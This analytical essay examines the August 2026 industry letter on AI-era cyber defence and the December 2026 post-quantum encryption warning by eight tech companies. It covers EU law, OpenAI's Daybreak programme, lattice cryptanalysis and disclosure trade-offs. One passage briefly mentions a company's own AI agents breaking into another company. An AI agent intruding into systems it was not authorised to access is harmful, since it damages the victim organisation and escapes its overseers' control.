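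The signatories have a commercial interest in the appeal. SiliconANGLE reports that most of the security vendors on the list already sell AI products. TechInformed notes that 1Password, which makes password software, linked the appeal to its existing products. The signatories also ask governments to speed up trusted access, which would expand programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run, and some of the users would later become paying customers.

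It is harder to say how much of the danger the signatories create. In *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, Frank (2026) says he signed partly because the weaknesses already exist. This is true, and a hospital with an unpatched server was in danger long before language models existed. But exploiting a weakness also takes skill and time, and AI developers have greatly reduced how much of each an attacker needs. A developer can reply that open-weight models would reach similar skills some months later, whatever it did. That is a good argument for preparing defenders now, but it doesn't excuse a company whose own agents have broken into another company.

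The charge also fits some signatories much better than others. Visa and General Motors don't sell frontier models, and they would lose money from a successful attack on their own systems. Their signatures are better evidence of a real danger than a security vendor's, but they aren't strong evidence, because the two companies gave up almost nothing by signing.

In *Collective Cyber Defense*, Sreekanti writes on behalf of Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating security alerts. He concedes that signing a letter "patches nothing on its own", but values it because it puts signatories "on record about the standard their own AI systems should meet". This works where the letter is specific enough. The letter's phrase "significant funding" is too vague to hold a company to, but a customer of Prophet Security can ask to see which AI agent took which action and who was responsible for it,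 and can quote the letter if the company has no answer.

Flyingpenguin objects that the signatories offer no data for their forecast, although several of them have suffered large breaches and could have contributed their own. The criticism is fair, but other evidence supports the forecast. On 18 August three US agencies, including CISA and the FBI, had warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, which run machinery in waterworks and factories. The rise in the NCSC's reports of AI-assisted attacks in November also fits the forecast.

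More seriously, Gallagher disputes that defenders have a window to act at all. He accepts that AI can find old flaws, but calls the pace of repair in critical infrastructure "glacial", because operators must negotiate maintenance windows and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. Gallagher adds, in Alger's collection of comments on the letter, that people can no longer make repairs fast enough to keep up with AI-driven threats.

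If a plant stops for maintenance every six months, a patch released at a random time waits three months on average before anyone can install it. CrowdStrike, which signed the letter and sells security products, found that attackers adopted 88% of newly published demonstration exploits within 48 hours in the first half of 2026. Finding flaws faster does not shorten the three-month wait. The signatories' advice to protect unpatchable systems in other ways is reasonable, but somebody at the plant has to know the machinery well enough to do it safely.

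### What European law already requires

Some of this is now mandatory for companies that sell connected products in the European Union. The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, two weeks after the letter. Makers of "products with digital elements", which range from software to smart doorbells, must report severe incidents and any vulnerability they learn attackers are exploiting.

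Suppose a maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw in its pump controller. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it has a fix ready on 30 September, its final report is due by 14 October. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA. A maker that ignores these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

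The Act as it stands falls short of The Next Web's description of it as the letter's voluntary request "written as a legal duty". Its reporting rules specify when the maker must inform the authorities but not how soon it must repair the pump controller, and they do not cover a known flaw that nobody is exploiting yet. The Act's broader duties to build secure products and deal with their vulnerabilities apply only from December 2027. The Act also places no duty on the waterworks that has to install the fix, and it provides no money or training.

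The Act is narrower in scope but, unlike the letter, it specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, and it allows an authority to punish those who don't. The reports are confidential at first, so only officials can check each one.

A second EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers many of the operators the signatories want to help, including hospitals, energy companies and water suppliers. It also covers cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which must manage their security risks and send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The letter these three companies signed gives them no specific duties as cloud providers.

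NIS2 also shows how slowly governments can act even when legally bound to. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to do so, and of the four, only the Netherlands had finished by late August. The letter's signatories ask governments for similar coordination, but with no deadline and no court to enforce it.

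In the United States, the letter could gain some legal force indirectly. American companies that suffer a breach often have to show that they had "reasonable safeguards", and The National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Coalition Calls for Collective Action as AI Changes the Threat Landscape* suggests that the measures needed to meet that standard may have changed. After an attack, a victim's lawyers could quote the letter to argue that the company should have known the danger was growing. This argument would be strongest against a signatory, which had itself called for urgent repairs. But the letter would not help the lawyers much with details, because it sets no deadline for installing patches.

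### What followed

On 3 September, a week after the letter, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical support for operators of essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) refers to the letter, and the programme offers much of what the signatories had asked of frontier AI companies. It gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. OpenAI wants defenders to use all of the support within six months, by early March 2027.

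The letter probably did not cause the programme. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI outlined three commitments of its own when it published the letter, including subsidised access for such organisations. OpenAI had probably planned the two announcements together, in which case the letter prepared the audience for the programme.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI's $1 billion in support is worth. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the support is not cash, and that OpenAI has published no list price to measure the discount against. Suppose OpenAI charges a water company $20,000 for access that it values at $100,000. It could count the difference as an $80,000 subsidy. But if running the models costs OpenAI $30,000, it has given up only $10,000, and it may have gained a long-term customer.

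The Next Web would judge the programme by how many organisations it adds to the roughly 2,000 that already used Daybreak. That is a better measure than the dollar amount, although an organisation with access may still fix nothing. The article notes that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) also says that many operators need more staff who understand the physical systems they protect.

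OpenAI has tried to address part of this problem through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which supports thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, schools and public hospitals. The pilot provides model access, guided training and help with repairs. MS-ISAC's parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security, signed the letter. According to flyingpenguin, CISA had ended its funding agreement with MS-ISAC in September 2025.

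No other signatory appears to have announced money, staff or a deadline that it attributed to the letter, and no government seems to have cited it as a reason for new spending. Some later work matches the letter's requests. In October, for example, Anthropic began sending engineers to defenders of power grids and water systems. But Anthropic had been running Project Glasswing since April and had its own reasons to extend it.

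Some defenders have also reported fixes, which are better evidence of progress than access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how ENISA used the company's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have published fixes. OpenAI's models also helped Poland's response team, CERT Polska, find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. The team then confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed, the kind of check the signatories had asked for. OpenAI presents this work as part of Daybreak, which it launched in May, so the work might well have happened without the letter.

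## The encryption warning of December 2026: eight companies and the US government

On 2 December 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to switch from the encryption that protects much of the internet to methods that the US government had already standardised. Unlike the signatories of the August letter, the eight companies asked for a single change, but they did not explain why it was urgent. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that part of the reason was that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption in use.

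### What public-key encryption does

Two computers can easily keep a conversation secret once they share a key, a long random number that both use to scramble and unscramble messages. But a browser and a bank's server that have never been in contact must first agree on a key over a network where others may be listening. Public-key encryption makes this possible with pairs of linked keys. The server publishes one and keeps the other private. Anybody can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it.

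Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website, and phones use them to reject software updates that did not come from the phone's maker.

RSA, the oldest of the widely used methods, works because multiplying is much easier than undoing a multiplication. The key's owner picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Most people can multiply 61 by 53 on paper in a minute, but would need longer to find the two factors of 3,233. In a common size of RSA key, the product has 617 digits, and no publicly known method can factor such a number on today's computers in a useful time.

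Elliptic curve cryptography is newer and faster, and is the default in modern browsers and phones. A computer takes an agreed point on a curve and "adds" it to itself a secret number of times. The final point is public, but working back from it to the secret number is extremely slow. For a common key size, the best publicly known general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take more than ten trillion years on a machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second.

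Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed. A mathematical weakness is such a shortcut, and its effect can be trivial or disastrous. If it reduced the 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁰, the same machine would still need about 42 billion years, but at 2⁶⁴ steps it would finish in 18 seconds. These figures are invented, and neither the companies nor the agencies have published how large the real shortcuts are.

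A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, but today's quantum computers are far too small. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) puts the largest number that one has factored without cheating at 15. Governments and companies nevertheless began years ago to prepare post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to withstand quantum attacks. The US standards institute, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. They include ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

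### Why data recorded today may be read later

Someone who taps a cable can store encrypted traffic, including the messages two computers used to agree on a key. If they can break the key agreement ten years later, they can read the whole conversation. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that, according to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, adversaries are already doing it.

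A patch protects a database from the day it is installed, but new encryption can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Suppose a hospital sends medical records over the internet, and each record should stay private for 20 years. The hospital switches to post-quantum encryption in 2030, and in 2038 somebody breaks the old method. Anyone who recorded the hospital's traffic from 2026 to 2030 can then read it, although even the oldest records should have stayed private for another eight years.

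Signatures carry a different risk. As soon as attackers can forge them, they can pose as a bank's website or send false updates to every device that still trusts the old method, but forging a signature in 2038 does not reveal a conversation from 2026.

### What has to change, and by when

A connection is protected only if both ends support the new method. If 90% of browsers and 60% of servers support it, and support at one end is independent of support at the other, about 54% of connections are protected (0.9 × 0.6). Raising the servers' share to 90% would increase that to 81%. This part of the migration is well advanced. By October 2025, Cloudflare was using post-quantum encryption for more than half of the human (non-automated) traffic on its network.

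As with patches, cloud providers can upgrade the services they run, but customers have to upgrade whatever they install on rented machines.

Certificates are further behind. A website's certificate is a file signed by a certificate authority, a company that browser makers trust, to confirm that a public key belongs to that site. The authority, the website's owner and the browser maker all have to support the new signatures, which are also much larger. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic curve signature, and a browser usually checks several signatures for each new connection.

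Devices are the hardest part to update. Many contain a "root of trust", a component that checks the device's basic software, or firmware, against a key set at the factory. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that the algorithms used for this check "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". A pump controller bought in 2026 to run for 15 years will be in use until 2041.

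Governments had already set deadlines before the December warning.

| Who | What has to be done | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of equipment for US national security systems | Meet the NSA's newer list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0 | 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Post-quantum key agreement | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
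| US federal agencies, other systems | Complete the migration | 2035 |
| Large organisations in the UK | Have a plan, then complete the migration | 2028 and 2035 |

According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the federal dates come from a June 2026 memo by the White House budget office, though other reporters attribute them to the executive order President Trump signed that month. The UK dates are NCSC recommendations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. None of these deadlines binds ordinary private companies.

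### From rumours to a warning

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shares findings on lattice cryptography with several outside cryptographers |
| 27 November | The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" that will not endanger systems in use |
| 28 November | The Guardian describes rumours of findings at AI companies; the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says it has seen no specific information about an immediate practical threat |
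| 29 November | Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, links to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, and speculation grows |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers and the review group assesses them |
| 2 December | The NSA tells operators of national security systems to speed up their migration; it also issues a joint statement with two other US agencies; the eight companies back the government |
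| 3 December | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found the weaknesses behind the warning |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm this in a statement of their own |

The eight companies posted their text late on 2 December in the United States, so some reports date it to the 3rd.

The review group has 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia. They serve in a personal capacity and advise on disclosure, informing those affected and planning for broken encryption. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the group had not explained how it would choose incidents or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Weis, an Anthropic employee who publicised the group, said it was independent of the company and that his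 post was not meant as a hint. But people will draw conclusions from a post about a group for cryptographic emergencies in the middle of such rumours, whatever he intended.

### The lattice papers were a separate matter

The papers of 30 November describe an attack on the type of mathematics behind the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic's main result is a method that would run on a future quantum computer and would beat older methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses.

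A simplified example shows how an attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose the old method takes 2 to the power of *n*/4 steps for a key of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ *n*)³. At size 1,024, the old method takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the new method is far slower. At size 16,384, the old method takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes 2²⁷⁴⁴. The new method is faster at that size, but nobody could carry out either attack.

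The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the real attack "galactic". The attack would require a number of operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). But the group expects someone to improve the attack soon. Anthropic, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the "structured" lattices that make the two standards efficient, while its other three papers had raised its confidence in slower, unstructured lattices.

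The group recommended continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. If a browser and a server build their shared key from both an elliptic curve exchange and ML-KEM, an attacker has to break both. Hybrids are especially useful when experts have doubts about both the old methods and the new ones.

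It also recommended agility, which means designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace one algorithm with another. A company that writes ML-KEM into 300 programs meets today's standard but will have to change all 300 again if someone breaks that algorithm. If the programs share one encryption component, the company only has to change that component.

### What is established, and what is not

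Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same statement on 5 December, saying that the weaknesses behind the government's warning were unrelated to the lattice papers. The UK's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed, told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat.

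| Stated by the companies or governments | Not disclosed |
|---|---|
| Researchers at both companies found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models | Whether the two companies found the same weaknesses |
| The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some cryptography in use | Which algorithms and key sizes |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | How much work an attack would take, and on what kind of computer |
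| The companies told the US government promptly | When they found the weaknesses and when they reported them |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | Who checked this, and how |

Everything in the left-hand column depends on the word of the two companies and of governments that learned of the matter from them, directly or indirectly. The NCSC's statement adds some weight because a second government's specialists risked their reputation by making it. But Whitehouse did not say in the quoted remarks whether his staff had checked the mathematics themselves. The review group's published assessment covers only the lattice papers.

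Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, came closest to naming the algorithms. He wrote on X that Cloudflare had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal". When people asked what administrators should assume was affected, he singled out RSA and elliptic curves (Sabin and Olson, 2026, *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning*). His answer does not confirm that either method has a new weakness.

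The NSA's guidance does not confirm it either. The agency told operators to find and remove several widely used methods but did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened them, as Matishak and Martin point out in *Feds* (2026). None of these methods had its approval for national security systems anyway. The NSA even suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot move yet.

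### A "significant threat" that is not "immediate and widespread"

On 2 December the NSA wrote that the new discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented a "significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. In a joint statement on the NSA's website the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA said they had found no "immediate and widespread threat".

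The two descriptions can both be true, because a threat can be significant and still years away. The joint wording is also consistent with a threat that is immediate but affects few people. Suppose breaking one key took several months and $50 million of computing. No criminal would spend that to read a shopper's card number, but a hostile state might spend it on a military network. The NSA's notice went to the owners of such networks, whose information often has to stay secret for decades, while the joint statement was for everyone.

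Even so, the agencies could have prevented much of the confusion with one more sentence on who should worry first. A hospital manager who read both texts on the same day would have learned that the threat was significant, that it was not immediate, and that "industry" should upgrade "expeditiously". The joint statement gives no timelines or technical requirements, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) observes. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

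### Why this request could achieve more than most

The companies' joint statement has only two substantive sentences. The companies say they "strongly support" the government's guidance to adopt NIST's standards as soon as possible and are "working to support" others in making the change. This is a weak commitment because it has no date or amount.

The warning's request is unusually good because it asks for one action that anyone can look up. NIST's standards are public and free to use, so a company can act without waiting for an invitation, buying a particular product or knowing what the AI models found. During the Meltdown embargo, smaller cloud providers could do little because both the flaw and the remedy were secret. In December 2026 the briefed companies again knew more than their competitors, but the remedy was public.

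The signatories can also make many of the needed changes themselves. Google, Apple and Microsoft make the most widely used browsers and operating systems. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run large clouds, and Cloudflare handles connections for millions of websites. When Google updates Chrome and Cloudflare updates its machines, the connections between them change without the visitor or the website's owner doing anything. The August letter's signatories had no comparable way to repair a water company's systems.

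Outsiders can also check part of the progress. Anyone who connects to a public website can see which method the two computers used to agree on a key, and Cloudflare publishes the share of its traffic that uses post-quantum encryption. That share passed 50% more than a year before the warning, so only a faster rise afterwards would suggest that the warning helped. Progress on signatures and internal networks is harder to check, and outsiders can see almost nothing about how machines inside a company's data centre encrypt the traffic between them.

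Only OpenAI and Anthropic set a new date for their own systems in the December statements. They plan to move their migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems earlier. Among the other signatories, Google and Cloudflare had already published targets of 2029, and Microsoft had published a target of 2033. The joint text did not repeat those targets or bring them forward.

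The date is the strongest evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic believe their own warning. Compressing several years of engineering into a few months costs money and delays other work, which the companies would be unlikely to accept if they doubted the threat. The evidence would be stronger if they had defined "critical systems" or promised to publish a report when they finished. Both companies are young and have less old equipment than Microsoft or Oracle, so the others will probably take longer.

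### Do hints do more harm than good?

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Others told CNN that the lack of information before Anthropic's announcement had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

The order of events made the confusion worse. On Monday, news outlets ran headlines saying that an AI had found an attack on quantum-resistant encryption, and on Wednesday the government told the operators of its most sensitive networks to adopt quantum-resistant encryption immediately. An administrator who read only the headlines could have concluded that the new methods were the weak ones and put off the migration.

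Even specialists guessed at the reasons for the warning. Nicholas DiCola of the security firm Zero Networks told Infosecurity Magazine he thought a rumour about AI cracking RSA had prompted the NSA to act. The magazine named the lattice papers as an example of the advances that worried the agency. But a US official had said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

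In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She points out that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any encryption that people use. Her advice suits the lattice papers well. Anthropic had given cryptographers two weeks to study them, and if nobody had hinted at the result in the last few days, the public would have received it together with an independent assessment. Her advice is harder to apply to the other weaknesses, because the government wanted people to act before anyone could explain why.

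Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, drew the opposite conclusion and called for the mathematics to be published openly. Outside experts could then check the claim, work out which systems to replace first and look for related weaknesses. Cryptographers normally trust a method only after many people have tried publicly to break it. OpenAI and Anthropic use this argument to defend testing their models on cryptography, but they withhold the results from most of the people who could test them further.

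Publication also has an advantage for systems that no single organization runs, such as public blockchains. A cloud provider can upgrade quietly after a confidential briefing, but thousands of independent participants have to discuss and adopt any change to a blockchain in the open.

The argument for delay is that the flaw can't be patched quickly. Project Zero's 90-day deadline works because one vendor can write a fix in that time. Here the fix is to replace the encryption method in browsers, servers, certificates and devices worldwide, which takes years. If the companies published a practical attack today, attackers could immediately use it on systems whose owners had no chance to replace them, and on any recorded traffic. If the attack is not yet practical, others might improve it. This is a much better argument for secrecy than most companies have when they ask for more time to fix a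 product.

Secrecy offers less protection over time, however. OpenAI and Anthropic cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy will not last. If the chance that somebody else finds the same weakness were 3% a month, it would reach about 19% by the end of June 2027, when OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have finished migrating. It would reach about 78% by the end of 2030, the first federal deadline, and 96% by the end of 2035. At that rate, secrecy would protect the companies that migrate first fairly well and the slowest organisations hardly at all.

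The real rate is unknown, but it is probably high if two companies found the same weakness within a few months of each other. That is one reason the public would benefit from knowing whether they did.

Theft could end the secrecy sooner. A new attack algorithm may fit on a few pages, so it is easier to steal than a model's weights, and foreign intelligence services have a clear motive to steal it. The two companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on common encryption. Outsiders cannot check the first two measures, and the third does not apply to other companies' models.

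On balance, the companies are justified in withholding the method for now, but withholding everything else is harder to defend. They could let the review group examine the weaknesses confidentially and publish a rough estimate of the resources an attack would need, such as "beyond any criminal but perhaps within reach of a large state". They could also publish a hash of their findings, as Anthropic does for unfixed software flaws, so that everyone could later confirm what the companies had known. The most useful step would be to set a date for publication or for a public review of the decision, because without one the organisations that have to migrate have only the deadlines they set themselves.

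Whether to name the affected algorithms is harder to decide, because naming them would tell rival researchers where to look. But Prince has already told administrators to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected, so anyone who wants to search has a starting point, while defenders still have to guess which algorithms are affected.

### Devices and systems the eight companies do not run

The signatories can protect a visitor's connection to Cloudflare, but the data usually continues to a server that the website's owner runs. If that server is old, the connection to it may still depend on RSA. A bank may also have hundreds of internal programs, each with its own encryption, that Google and Amazon cannot update. MeriTalk reports that the security firm QuSecure considers such separate implementations one reason these changes take years.

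The first step is therefore an inventory. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists this among the NSA's instructions, along with writing the new standards into purchases and planning to replace hardware that cannot be updated. If the water company had asked for replaceable algorithms in its contract for the pump controllers, it could update the controllers in 2030 instead of buying new ones. The NSA's rule for new equipment from January 2027 may also help civilian buyers if manufacturers decide to build one version for everybody.

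The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that their owners cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Isolation may suit a pump controller, but not a payment terminal or a car that receives updates by radio, because these have to communicate to be useful.

On many blockchains, cryptocurrency holders prove ownership with an elliptic curve signature. Developers can offer a new kind of signature, but each holder has to move their coins to an address that uses it, which none of the eight companies can do for them. People who have lost their keys can never move their coins.

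Hindustan Times' *Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft back stronger encryption* reports that Prince also wrote that the world was not doomed and that businesses still had time to prepare. He may well be right about businesses that use Cloudflare, but the owner of a 15-year-old controller has much less time, and nothing the eight companies promised helps that owner find the necessary money and engineers.
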